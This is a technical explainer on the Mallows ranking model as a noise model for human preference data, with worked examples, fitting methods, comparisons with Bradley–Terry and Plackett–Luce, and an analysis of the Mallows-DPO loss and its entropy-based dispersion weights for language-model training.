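# The Mallows ranking model as a noise model for preference learning, and Mallows-DPO

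## How the Mallows model describes scattered rankings

The Mallows model is a probability distribution over rankings. It describes how different people's rankings scatter around one central ranking, with a single number for how widely they scatter. The English statistician Colin Mallows published it in 1957 in "Non-null ranking models", in *Biometrika*. (In a null model, every ranking is equally likely.) *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, by Alimohammadi and Asgari, lists uses including recommendation, voting and aligning language models with human preferences. *MallowsPO*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), uses the model to fine-tune language models, with a method they first called Mallows-DPO.

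Suppose six raters rank the same three chatbot answers, A, B and C. Four rank them ABC, one ACB and one CAB. A system that learns from these rankings needs a rule for how much to trust each one. The rater who gave CAB may have made a mistake or may like C best, and one ranking isn't enough to tell which. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's judgements, depends on combining ranked preferences from several annotators, and that standard pipelines combine them in a single central step.

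A noise model gives the probability of each possible answer from a rater, given the true or typical order. Which term fits depends on the application. Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, distinguish the case where one correct ranking exists and people report it with errors from the case where people have different preferences. They study the second case, but the formula is the same in both.

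### The formula and the two distances

Under the Mallows model, the probability that a rater gives the ranking μ is

P(μ) = φ^d(μ, μ0) / Z

where μ0 is the central ranking and d(μ, μ0) is the distance between the two rankings. The dispersion parameter φ is a number from 0 to 1. Z is the sum of φ^d over all possible rankings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Each extra unit of distance from the central ranking μ0 multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. As φ approaches 0, even one unit of distance makes a ranking very rare, and almost everyone gives μ0. At φ = 1, distance has no effect, so all rankings are equally likely. Chen and colleagues give the example of "1 + 1 = ?", where people will mostly agree on the answer and φ should be near 0. They contrast it with the question of the best US city to live in, where people will agree much less. Many papers write the same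 model as e^(−λd), where d is the distance and λ = −ln φ.

Mallows worked with two distances. Kendall distance is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. Spearman distance is the sum of squared differences between the items' positions in the two rankings. Chen and colleagues note that the mathematician Persi Diaconis suggested the general form of the model in 1988, along with other distances that can replace these two.

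Three items have only six possible rankings, so every probability is easy to calculate by hand. In this example, ABC is the central ranking and φ = 0.5.

| Ranking, best first | Kendall distance | Probability (Kendall) | Spearman distance | Probability (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.651 |
| ACB | 1 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.163 |
| BAC | 1 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.163 |
| BCA | 2 | 0.095 | 6 | 0.010 |
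| CAB | 2 | 0.095 | 6 | 0.010 |
| CBA | 3 | 0.048 | 8 | 0.003 |

Under Kendall distance the weights are 1, 0.5 (twice), 0.25 (twice) and 0.125, which add up to Z = 2.625. Lu and Boutilier give this sum as a product with one factor per item, 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) and so on, so it can be computed without listing the rankings. Here the product is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. Under Spearman distance the weights add up to 1.535.

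The Spearman distance between (1,2,3) and (3,2,1) is 8, not 4 as stated in the main text of the paper by Chen and colleagues. The first and last items each move two places and the middle item stays put, so the sum of squared moves is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. A table in the paper's appendix gives the correct value.

The same φ produces quite different amounts of scatter under the two distances. At φ = 0.5, the central ranking gets 38% of the probability under one and 65% under the other, so φ values fitted with different distances can't be compared directly. That probability also depends on the number of items. With ten items, φ = 0.5 and Kendall distance, Z is about 296, so only about one rater in 296 gives exactly the central ranking. The scatter is still modest, because an average ranking reverses about 7 of the 45 pairs.

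The value of φ determines how much evidence each rater's ranking gives a learner. Suppose the learner is deciding whether the central ranking is ABC or ACB. Under Kendall distance, each rater who puts B above C multiplies the odds in favour of ABC by 1/φ, and each rater who puts C above B divides them by the same factor. That factor is 2 at φ = 0.5 but only about 1.11 at φ = 0.9, so the learner needs many more raters at φ = 0.9 to tell the two rankings apart.

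### Where the model comes from

The formula makes probability fall with distance, and Mallows motivated it with a concrete account of how a judge produces a ranking. The judge compares every pair of items once, and each comparison is independent of the others. If the results form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the judge discards them all and starts again, reporting a ranking only when the comparisons are consistent. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, credits this scheme to Babington Smith in 1950, with some doubt about the exact source. Its general form needs a separate probability for every pair, or 45 for ten items.

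Mallows reduced the number of parameters. In his model, the log-odds of a correct comparison are the sum of a constant and a term that grows with the gap between the two items in the central ranking. Keeping only one of these terms gives a model based on one of the two distances.

Take the constant part alone. Every comparison is then wrong with the same probability p, whichever items are in it. If a ranking reverses d of the N pairs, its probability is proportional to

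p^d × (1 − p)^(N − d) = (1 − p)^N × (p / (1 − p))^d

The factor (1 − p)^N is the same for every ranking, so a ranking's probability is proportional to φ^d, where φ = p/(1 − p) and d is the Kendall distance. Solving for 1 − p gives the probability that a comparison is right, 1/(1 + φ), which is two-thirds at φ = 0.5.

Lu and Boutilier trace this constant-error judge to Condorcet, who in 1785 imagined voters trying to tell which policies would benefit society most, each with the same better-than-even chance of ordering any pair correctly. For three alternatives, Condorcet proved that the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings is the most likely to be correct.

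With the growing part alone, the odds of correctly comparing two items s places apart in the central ranking are 1 to φ^(2s), so the judge rarely confuses the best item with the worst but often confuses neighbours. Multiplying the factors φ^(2s) for all the reversed pairs gives φ raised to twice the sum of their gaps, and that exponent is the Spearman distance. In CBA, for instance, the reversed pairs have gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is 8.

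Spearman distance penalises long-range mistakes more heavily than Kendall distance does. Chen and colleagues give an example with four items in the central order ABCD. The rankings BADC and ACDB each reverse two pairs, so they are equally likely under Kendall distance. But BADC only swaps neighbours, while ACDB moves B down two places. Their Spearman distances are 4 and 6, so ACDB is less likely under that measure. The difference can be much larger in long lists. Swapping two items with 97 others between them gives a Spearman distance of 2 × 98² = 19,208 and a Kendall distance of 195.

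The Kendall version is called Mallows's φ model and the Spearman version is called Mallows's θ model, so the two versions of the training method are named Mallows-DPO-φ and Mallows-DPO-θ.

### How often a ranking keeps two items in order

Much human feedback consists of single comparisons, so it helps to know how often a ranking drawn from the model puts a given pair in its central order. Marden warns against equating this frequency with the judge's chance of getting that one comparison right. The judge discards circular results, so the remaining rankings have a different mix of right and wrong pairs from the raw comparisons.

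For the Kendall version there is an exact formula, which Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014), in *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, credit to Mallows's 1957 paper. If two items stand s places apart in the central ranking, a random ranking keeps them in order with probability

(s + 1) / (1 − φ^(s+1)) − s / (1 − φ^s)

The formula matches the three-item table. A ranks above B in ABC, ACB and CAB, whose probabilities add up to 0.667, and the formula for s = 1 gives 2/0.75 − 1/0.5 = 0.667. A ranks above C in ABC, ACB and BAC, whose probabilities add up to 0.762, and the formula for s = 2 gives the same value.

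For neighbours in the central ranking μ0, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + φ), the same as for a single raw comparison. Swapping two neighbours in an observed ranking reverses the order of that pair but leaves the total number of disagreements with μ0 among all other pairs unchanged. Each ranking with the pair in order therefore corresponds to one with the pair reversed that is φ times as likely. The probability is higher for items further apart. At φ = 0.5, it is 0.934 for items five places apart and 0.996 for those ten places apart. At φ = 0.9, it rises slowly, from 0.526 for neighbours to 0.677 for items ten places apart.

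Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that, because neighbouring items are the hardest to tell apart, the probability that one item ranks above another is never strictly between φ/(1 + φ) and 1/(1 + φ). At φ = 0.5, this rules out probabilities between one third and two thirds. A learner can therefore settle the order of any two items with a limited number of questions. However, when φ is low, the model cannot represent a near-tie between two particular items.

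In the Spearman version, the probability of a correct order differs between a single comparison and the finished rankings, even for neighbouring items. With three items and φ = 0.5, the judge compares A with B correctly with probability 0.8, but the finished rankings have them in order with probability 0.824. For A and C, the probabilities are 0.941 and 0.977. Chen and colleagues call the raw Spearman probability "inconsistent" for a pair of this kind, but use it for Mallows-DPO-θ because it leads to a simple loss.

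### Drawing a ranking by insertion

Researchers often need to draw random rankings from the model, to test a fitting method or to fill in the parts of a ranking that a rater left out. Simulating the judge's pairwise comparisons until they form a consistent ranking is a poor way to do this. At φ = 0.5, seven in nine attempts succeed with three items, but only about one in 280,000 succeeds with ten.

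A far better method for Kendall distance builds the ranking one item at a time. Lu and Boutilier take it from work by Doignon and colleagues in 2004, under the name of the repeated insertion model. Go through the central ranking from best to worst and insert each item somewhere among those already in place. When the i-th item arrives, i − 1 others are there. It goes to the bottom, or jumps over k of them, with probability

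φ^k / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1))

where k = 0 means the bottom.

With φ = 0.5, the ranking starts with only A. B goes below A with probability 1/1.5 = 0.667 and above it with probability 0.333. C then goes to the bottom with probability 1/1.75 = 0.571, to the middle with 0.286 and to the top with 0.143. The ranking CAB requires B below A and C at the top, so its probability is 0.667 × 0.143 = 0.095, as in the table.

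The insertion procedure works because each jump over an earlier item reverses exactly one pair, and no later insertion can undo that reversal. The numerators of the insertion probabilities multiply to φ^d, where d is the Kendall distance, and the denominators multiply to Z, which gives the product formula for Z. Sampling a ranking of ten items takes ten random choices, and no samples are rejected.

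The trick fails for Spearman distance, because an item's final position depends on where all the later items land, and the squared differences do not split up item by item. *Mallows permutation models with L¹ and L² distances I* (2021) instead analyses hit-and-run algorithms, which repeatedly change a ranking at random until it follows the right distribution, though working out how many rounds that takes is a separate mathematical question.

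### Scores instead of positions

Most preference training for language models uses a different noise model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers item 1 to item 2 is

σ(r1 − r2), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The probability of a preference depends on the difference between two scores, which can be any size. If A, B and C have scores 2.0, 1.9 and 0, raters prefer A to B with probability 0.525 and B to C with probability 0.870. The Kendall version of the Mallows model assigns the same probability to both pairs because the items in each pair are adjacent in the ranking.

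Marden shows that the judge in the Spearman version makes Bradley–Terry comparisons with equally spaced scores. Each step down the central ranking lowers the score by −2 log φ. At φ = 0.5 this is 1.386, and σ(1.386) = 0.8, the probability found above for neighbours.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with the Bradley–Terry model underneath. Chen and colleagues set out the derivation, which begins with the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref for the reference model, the one before preference training. The goal is to make the average score r(x, y) high while paying a penalty, β times a standard measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. For any given scores, the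 best π has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / K(x)

K(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log K(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the scores of the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l, and in that difference K(x) cancels. What remains is βΔ, with the margin

Δ = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

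The margin is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The probability of the rater's choice is then σ(βΔ), and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm:

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

The language model's probabilities imply the scores, so no separate model of them is necessary. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The loss falls as Δ grows.

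A larger β holds the trained model closer to the reference model. If raters prefer one answer nine times in ten, βΔ must reach 2.2 to match that rate, which requires a margin Δ of 22 at β = 0.1 but only 4.4 at β = 0.5. DPO uses the same β for every prompt, whether raters nearly all agree or split evenly. Mallows-DPO-θ multiplies βΔ by −2 log φ(x), with a separate φ for each prompt.

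## Fitting the model to ranked and pairwise feedback

Fitting the Mallows model to raters' answers means estimating the central ranking μ0 and the dispersion parameter φ. When every rater ranks every item and the model uses Kendall distance, μ0 can be estimated first because the best choice of μ0 does not depend on φ.

### Finding the central ranking

If the distances from a candidate for μ0 to the N raters' rankings add up to D, the probability of the whole set of rankings is φ^D / Z^N. Z is the same for every candidate and φ is below 1, so the candidate with the smallest D makes the data most likely. Statisticians call it the Kemeny ranking, after the mathematician John Kemeny.

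Suppose ten raters rank the answers A, B and C. Five give ABC, two ACB, two BAC and one CBA. Seven raters put A above B, seven put B above C, and nine put A above C. The ranking ABC disagrees with three raters on A and B, three on B and C, and one on A and C, so its total number of disagreements is D = 7. The totals are 11 for ACB and BAC, 19 for BCA and CAB, and 23 for CBA. ABC has the lowest total, so it is the Kemeny ranking.

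This case is easy because the three majorities fit into one order. Majorities can also form a cycle, with most raters putting A above B, B above C and C above A. Any ranking then contradicts at least one majority, and the best fit is the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all raters. With many items, the cycles overlap. Tang (2018), in *Mallows Ranking Models*, notes that finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. A computer can check all 120 possible rankings of five items, but 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18.

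For longer lists, the Borda and Copeland methods are quick substitutes for computing the Kemeny ranking. Borda sorts items by their average position, and Copeland sorts them by the number of pairwise majorities they win minus the number they lose. In the example, the average positions of A, B and C are 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, so Borda again gives ABC. Le Caillec and colleagues state a condition under which both methods give exactly the Kemeny ranking: if most raters prefer A to B and B to C, the majority for A over C must be at least as large as either of those two. Data from a Mallows model meet this condition once there are enough raters, because items further apart in the ranking are easier to order. If the methods disagree, there are probably too few raters or the model fits badly.

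The most likely centre is easier to find in the Spearman version. Sorting the items by average position gives the Borda ranking, which minimises the total Spearman distance and is therefore the most likely centre.

### Choosing φ

With μ0 fixed, the logarithm of the data's probability is D log φ − N log Z. It is highest at the φ for which the model's expected distance equals the observed mean distance, D/N. For n items, Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, give the expected Kendall distance as

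nφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i), with i running from 1 to n

The expected distance rises steadily with φ, so trying a few values is enough to find the φ that matches the ten raters' mean distance of 0.7. The expected distance is 0.58 at φ = 0.3 and 0.75 at φ = 0.4, and it reaches 0.7 at φ ≈ 0.37. The fitted model predicts 4.8 raters for ABC, 1.8 each for ACB and BAC, 0.7 each for BCA and CAB, and 0.2 for CBA. At this φ, the ten rankings are about 52 times as likely if the central ranking is ABC as if it is ACB.

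Under Spearman distance, the same ten rankings give φ ≈ 0.69, so a reported φ should come with the distance used to fit it. Papers also define φ differently. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) write the model as e^(−φd), where a larger φ means more accurate raters.

Tang proves that the estimate of −log φ is too high on average for any number of raters, so raters look more consistent than they are. One reason is that the fitted centre is the ranking closest to the raters' rankings, so the true centre is at least as far from them. In the extreme case of a single rater, the fitted centre is that rater's own ranking, so the mean distance and the fitted φ are both 0. Preference datasets for language models often have just one comparison per prompt, which is far too little to fit φ for that prompt. Mallows-DPO instead estimates φ(x) from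 the entropy of the language model's predictions.

### When raters give only pairs or partial rankings

A rater who is comparing A, B and C and says only that A is better than B could hold the ranking ABC, ACB or CAB. *Clustered Mallows Model* (2024) describes such answers as incomplete rankings, compatible with more than one complete ranking. The probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the compatible rankings. For a single pair, the pair-probability formula gives this sum directly. For several pairs from one rater, a common approach is to fill in the missing parts of the ranking by random sampling, refit the model and repeat.

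If raters cover all the pairs, the central ranking is still easy to find. Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, take a majority vote on each pair and then sort the items with an ordinary sorting algorithm. Rankings from the model keep each pair in its central order more often than not, so enough votes give the correct order for every pair. The number of rankings needed grows in proportion to log n/(1 − φ)². Increasing the number of items from 10 to 100 doubles it, while raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by 25.

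Pairwise comparisons give less information about φ than rankings do. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B. Then φ ≈ 0.43 if A and B are neighbours in the central ranking, but φ ≈ 0.60 if one other item is between them. Distinguishing these cases requires comparisons with the other items.

A learner that can choose which items to compare needs fewer comparisons. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes a method by Busa-Fekete and colleagues that repeats each comparison until the winner is clear at a chosen confidence level. To find the best item, the method compares the current winner with each remaining item in turn, keeping whichever wins. Finding the full ranking, or the whole distribution including φ, takes more comparisons.

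Other raters rank only their top few items. Tang treats such a ranking as a series of choices: the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. A choice that passes over k better items has a probability proportional to φ^k. The likelihood includes only the choices the rater made, so it doesn't require a sum over possible orderings of the unranked items. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) covers how to predict where a particular rater would have put the unranked items.

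### Two fits to real data

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used the Mallows model to compare five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One had no preference training, and the others learned from different selections or weightings of human raters. For the "Hard Panel" version, a lottery picked 145 raters to match the make-up of the US adult population. The "Soft Panel" version used all the raters, weighted by their chance of being picked. GPT-5.2, rather than citizens, produced the rankings for the Mallows fit. It ranked the five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, which gave 15,000 rankings.

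Sana and colleagues searched all 120 possible orders for the central ranking and then fitted φ. They repeated the fit on 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original rankings. Every refit gave the same order, with Hard Panel first and the untrained model last. For a smaller, one-billion-parameter model, 94% of refits gave the original order.

The reported φ is 0.219. If this were the φ in φ^d, the Hard Panel model would beat its nearest rival 82% of the time, but it did so only 57.6% of the time. The value makes sense as the coefficient in e^(−φd), which corresponds to φ ≈ 0.80 in the usual form and about 41% of pairs reversed. Individual rankings therefore scatter widely, but there are so many of them that the overall order is stable.

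GPT-5.2's rankings vary mostly between questions. Two of its rankings for the same question agreed on about 89% of pairs, while two independent rankings from the fitted Mallows model would agree on about 52%. The 15,000 rankings are therefore far from independent, and a bootstrap that resamples them one by one overstates the certainty of the result. The order of the models probably still holds, because when Sana and colleagues resampled whole questions, the Soft Panel model still beat the one trained on all raters equally, with a win rate between 50.6% and 53.4%.

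Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, fitted separate values of φ to experts and non-experts. Their 1,152 participants ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Many also predicted how other people would answer. The experts weren't labelled, so Hosseini and colleagues had to infer who they were when fitting the model. To test the fit, they simulated answers from the fitted model, refitted it to those answers and measured how much each parameter changed relative to its original value.

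| Parameter | Relative error, two groups | Relative error, three groups |
|---|---|---|
| φ for experts' own answers | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| φ for experts' predictions | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| φ for non-experts' own answers | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| φ for non-experts' predictions | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Share of experts | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The procedure recovers the experts' φ almost exactly with two groups, but its estimate is close to useless with three. The model itself generated the data, so even where the errors are small, the results don't show that real experts' rankings vary as the model assumes.

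The dataset also shows that a consensus can be wrong. For sets of four paintings, standard voting methods produced orders whose correlation with the true price order averaged −0.10. More raters would only make the estimate of this mistaken consensus more precise.

### Comparing φ across lists of different lengths

For a fixed φ, the average share of pairs that a ranking reverses falls as the number of items grows. At φ = 0.5, a ranking reverses on average about 30% of pairs with three items, 16% with ten and 2% with a hundred. An average of 30% with ten items requires a φ of about 0.73.

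Boehmer and colleagues found the effect in Spotify's daily charts. Charts with 50 to 60 songs gave φ ≈ 0.6 and charts with 160 songs gave φ ≈ 0.8, but both values correspond to about 5% of pairs reversed, so the longer charts were about as stable as the shorter ones. Rankings of American football teams and Tour de France cyclists also showed a steady level of disagreement regardless of list length.

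Their remedy is to normalise φ by using the expected distance divided by its value when all rankings are equally likely. At φ = 0.5, the normalised value is 0.60 with three items and 0.32 with ten. They imagine a company that fits φ = 0.5 to rankings of five conventional advertisements and φ = 0.9 to rankings of 25 provocative ones, and concludes that the provocative ones divide people far more. The shares of reversed pairs are about 25% and 35%, a much smaller difference than the raw values suggest. Preference data needs the same care when some prompts have two answers and others have eight.

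### Careless raters or opposing camps

A Mallows model with a single φ treats both mistakes and real differences in taste as random variation around one ranking. If five raters give ABC and five give CBA, every pair splits evenly and the fitted φ is 1, the value for raters who answer at random. If six give ABC and four give CBA, the fitted model has ABC as its central ranking and φ ≈ 0.72. It predicts that about one rater in ten will give CBA, but four did.

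Complete rankings reveal the camps because only two of the six possible rankings appear. Mao and Wu explain that one comparison per person cannot reveal them, because every pair splits evenly, as it would if people had random rankings. Two comparisons per person can, because everyone in the camps who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, whereas only a third would with random rankings.

The usual solution is a mixture of Mallows models, in which each group has its own central ranking and share of the raters. Mao and Wu show that complete rankings determine the centres and shares if all groups have the same known φ. The number of rankings needed rises steeply with noise. When φ goes from 0.90 to 0.95, it grows by a factor of about 4 for one centre, 16 for two or three, and 64 for four.

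Short rankings can make the groups impossible to recover, however much data is collected. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups, one ranking four answers ABCD and the other BADC. If each rater ranks only three of the four answers, the results are identical to those from groups with the rankings ABDC and BACD.

Their general result concerns the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings by choosing one item at a time according to its score. A mixture of k such models is unidentifiable when rankings have 2k − 1 items or fewer, meaning two different mixtures can produce identical data. Identifying two groups therefore requires rankings of at least four items, and identifying four groups requires at least eight. In a simulation with three or four groups, assigning raters to groups from 100,000 pairwise comparisons was about as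 accurate as random guessing.

Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings by generating extra answers with a language model and placing them below the ones people ranked. On a dataset where the groups were four scoring criteria, their method assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right group, compared with about 27% for mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, which is barely above chance. Placing the extra answers last is an approximation, since up to 19% of them did not score below the originals in a check.

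The 2k − 1 bound does not apply to Mallows mixtures. With a shared, known φ, complete rankings of three items are enough to identify two Mallows groups, but not two Plackett–Luce groups. In an appendix, Li and colleagues outline a Mallows version of their method that uses a distance penalising mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily, but they report no results for it.

### Choosing between Mallows and Bradley–Terry

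Bradley–Terry is usually the better choice when the gaps between items are uneven. In the Sana data, a Mallows model with φ = 0.80 gives the higher-ranked item in every neighbouring pair the same 55% win rate. The Bradley–Terry scores imply that Hard Panel beats its nearest rival 57% of the time and that Soft Panel beats the model trained on all raters 52% of the time, close to the observed 57.6% and 52.0%. The Mallows model is more attractive when there are many complete rankings and the goal is to measure how much people agree, since φ summarises agreement in one number.

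Bradley–Terry is also safer with very little data. Hao and Austerweil (2025), in *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)*, had only two to four partial rankings of the order in which signs of disease appear. In preliminary tests, the centres from repeated Mallows fits to the same data had an agreement of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical. Repeated Bradley–Terry fits had an agreement above 0.9, so Hao and Austerweil took the centre from Bradley–Terry and set the dispersion by hand. If only the order matters, the choice of model may make little difference. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, simulated rankings from a Mallows model and found that Elo, a rating system of the Bradley–Terry type, still recovered the order reliably.

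Mallows and Bradley–Terry can be compared on a particular dataset by fitting both to some of the raters' answers and comparing the average log-probability each gives to the other raters' answers. All answers from one rater should go on the same side of the split, and so should repeated judgements of one question. For complete rankings, Plackett–Luce replaces Bradley–Terry. Random guessing is a useful baseline, but even a correct model may improve on it only slightly. With five items, guessing gives an average log-probability of −4.79 per ranking, and a perfectly fitting Mallows model with φ = 0.80 gives −4.69. If the raters used for fitting were unanimous, the fitted φ is 0 and the model gives any dissenting answer from the other raters probability zero, so φ needs a small positive minimum.

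Two checks can show what is wrong with a model, which a score alone doesn't. The first compares the predicted and observed win rates for each pair of neighbouring items in the ranking. Observed win rates that vary from pair to pair are evidence for Bradley–Terry. The second tests whether one rater's answers are more correlated than the model allows, which would suggest that the raters fall into several groups.

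## Training a language model with Mallows-DPO

DPO uses the same β for "1 + 1 = ?" as for questions of taste, and Chen and colleagues wanted a loss that distinguishes between them. They wrote the reward for an answer as the product of a dispersion weight, which depends on the prompt, and a scaled reward, which depends on how the answer ranks among other answers to the same prompt.

### From ranks to a loss

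The derivation follows the same route as DPO's, but the reward is now the answer's place in the central ranking. Position 1 is best, so the reward is the negative position, −μ0(y|x). The best answer to a prompt has reward −1 and the fourth best has reward −4. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best trained model π satisfies

−μ0(y|x) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log K(x)

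Subtracting the equation for the rejected answer from the one for the preferred answer removes K(x) and leaves

μ0(y_l|x) − μ0(y_w|x) = βΔ

The quantity βΔ therefore replaces the number of places between the two answers, so training doesn't require working out the central ranking of all possible answers to a prompt, which would be infeasible.

In the Spearman version of the Mallows model, a judge correctly compares two answers s places apart with probability σ(c(x)s), where c(x) = −2 log φ(x). Replacing s with βΔ and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for Mallows-DPO-θ:

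loss = −log σ(c(x)βΔ)

The loss differs from the DPO loss only in the dispersion weight c(x). If c(x) is 1 for every prompt, which corresponds to φ ≈ 0.61, the two losses are identical.

Mallows-DPO-φ uses the pair-probability formula of the Kendall version instead. For a positive gap s, g(s) is the probability that this formula gives with φ(x) in place of φ. For a negative gap, g(s) = 1 − g(−s). The loss is −log g(βΔ). The function g is a link function, which means that it turns a gap into a probability. DPO and Mallows-DPO-θ both use the sigmoid as their link function. In Mallows-DPO-φ, the dispersion parameter is inside the link function, so there is no separate weight.

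### Estimating dispersion from entropy

Both losses require a value of φ(x) for every prompt, which Chen and colleagues estimate from the entropy of the language model's next-token predictions. They expect these predictions to concentrate on one token when φ(x) is near 0 and to spread evenly over all tokens when it is near 1. The entropy of a prediction ranges from 0, when one token has probability 1, to log k, when all k tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

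The estimate takes five steps:

1. Run the reference model over the preferred and the rejected answer, and compute the entropy of its next-token prediction at each position.
2. Average these entropies over both answers.
3. Divide the average by its maximum, log k.
4. Take the negative logarithm.
5. Multiply by a constant that makes the mean over the whole dataset equal to 1.

DPO already runs the reference model over both answers to compute the margin, so the entropies cost little extra.

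In an invented example, a model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so log k is 11.76. Its entropy on one pair averages 0.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), equivalent to a choice between about 1.6 equally likely tokens. On another pair it averages 2 nats, equivalent to about 7.4 equally likely tokens. Step 4 gives 3.16 for the first pair and 1.77 for the second. If the dataset holds equal numbers of each kind, the mean is 2.46 and the final weights are 1.28 and 0.72, so the first pair's weight is less than twice the second's even though their entropies differ by a factor of four.

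The final numbers serve as c(x). Rescaling makes them relative. A weight of 1.28 means a pair is more settled than the average pair in the dataset, but the share of people who would agree can't be read from it. The notation in later papers can mislead. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) calls the factor "contextual scaling" and writes it as φ(x), so a large φ(x) in its formulas means agreement.

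Although c(x) is supposed to depend only on the prompt, the estimate uses the two answers, so different pairs for one prompt get different weights. The answers' lengths can also matter, because the formula divides by the longer answer's length for both. If the shorter answer adds nothing to the sum after its last token, a large difference in length lowers the computed average entropy. With answers of 400 and 100 tokens, each at 1 nat per token, the average is about 0.63 instead of 1, and the weight rises by 19%.

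### Does entropy track human disagreement?

Chen and colleagues tested the dispersion estimate on synthetic data. They drew rankings from a Mallows model with a known φ, took the top item of each ranking as the winner and the bottom item as the loser, and applied the entropy formula to them. The result matched the true dispersion. However, the entropy in this test measures how much the simulated raters' choices vary, while training uses the entropy of a language model's tokens. The synthetic test cannot show whether the two are correlated.

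Even for simulated choices, the formula's accuracy varies with φ. With three items and φ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.14 before rescaling, while the true value of −log φ is 0.69. At φ = 0.1, it gives 1.13, while the true value is 2.30. The estimate increases with −log φ, as it should, but multiplying by a single constant can't correct both values.

They also list prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset with very low and very high weights. The low-weight prompts, where the method assumes people disagree, include requests for ways to reuse old magazines and for advice on becoming a famous writer. The high-weight prompts include which city the Summer Palace is in and whether the Battle of Waterloo took place in Belgium. The groupings mostly look sensible, though the low-weight group includes a question about why cartoon characters have four fingers. Weights vary widely across the dialogue dataset,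 while almost all of those for film reviews lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences are more dispersed in dialogue, but the weights are calculated without any human answers.

A model's entropy may not reflect how much people disagree. When a model explains photosynthesis, it can choose among many wordings, so its entropy may be high even if every rater prefers an accurate explanation to a wrong one. Its entropy may also be low when it gives a stock refusal, even if people disagree about whether it should refuse.

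The most encouraging evidence comes from opinion polls. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) gave ten small Llama and Mistral models 2,998 multiple-choice poll questions and asked which option they most agreed with. For every model, next-token entropy correlated at 0.5 or higher with the spread of people's answers, even though the models' ordering of the options matched the human ordering hardly better than chance. Some of the correlation may arise because the number of options differed between questions, and more options can raise entropy for both people and models.

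A larger study, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), found weaker results. It tested 30 open models and found weak to moderate correlations between model and human uncertainty on multiple-choice questions overall. On a set of 8,724 preference and opinion questions, with about 89 human respondents each, the correlations were consistently significant but very weak. For free answers, which are closest to what Mallows-DPO uses, entropy averaged over the tokens showed almost no relation to human uncertainty, though the study measured human uncertainty there by response time, not by the spread of answers. Instruction-tuned models also did worse than their base versions, which matters because preference training usually starts from a tuned model.

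A possible improvement is to use the model's internal activations. In the same study, a linear regression on the activations of Gemma 2 9B predicted the spread of human answers to general-knowledge questions with a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. Training such a regression requires some questions with many human answers. Another option is to compare several models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree substantially more on texts where human coders also disagree.

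Preference pairs raise a further difficulty, because disagreement often depends on the two answers rather than the prompt. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair, and found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, 38% and 44% arose at least partly from different preferences about the amount of detail. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. People might not have disagreed about two answers of similar length. If the shorter answer is counted as described above, the entropy formula would even give more weight to a pair with such unequal lengths.

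These datasets also allow a direct test of whether the entropy weight is lower for pairs on which the annotators disagreed. The difference in length between the two answers is a useful baseline.

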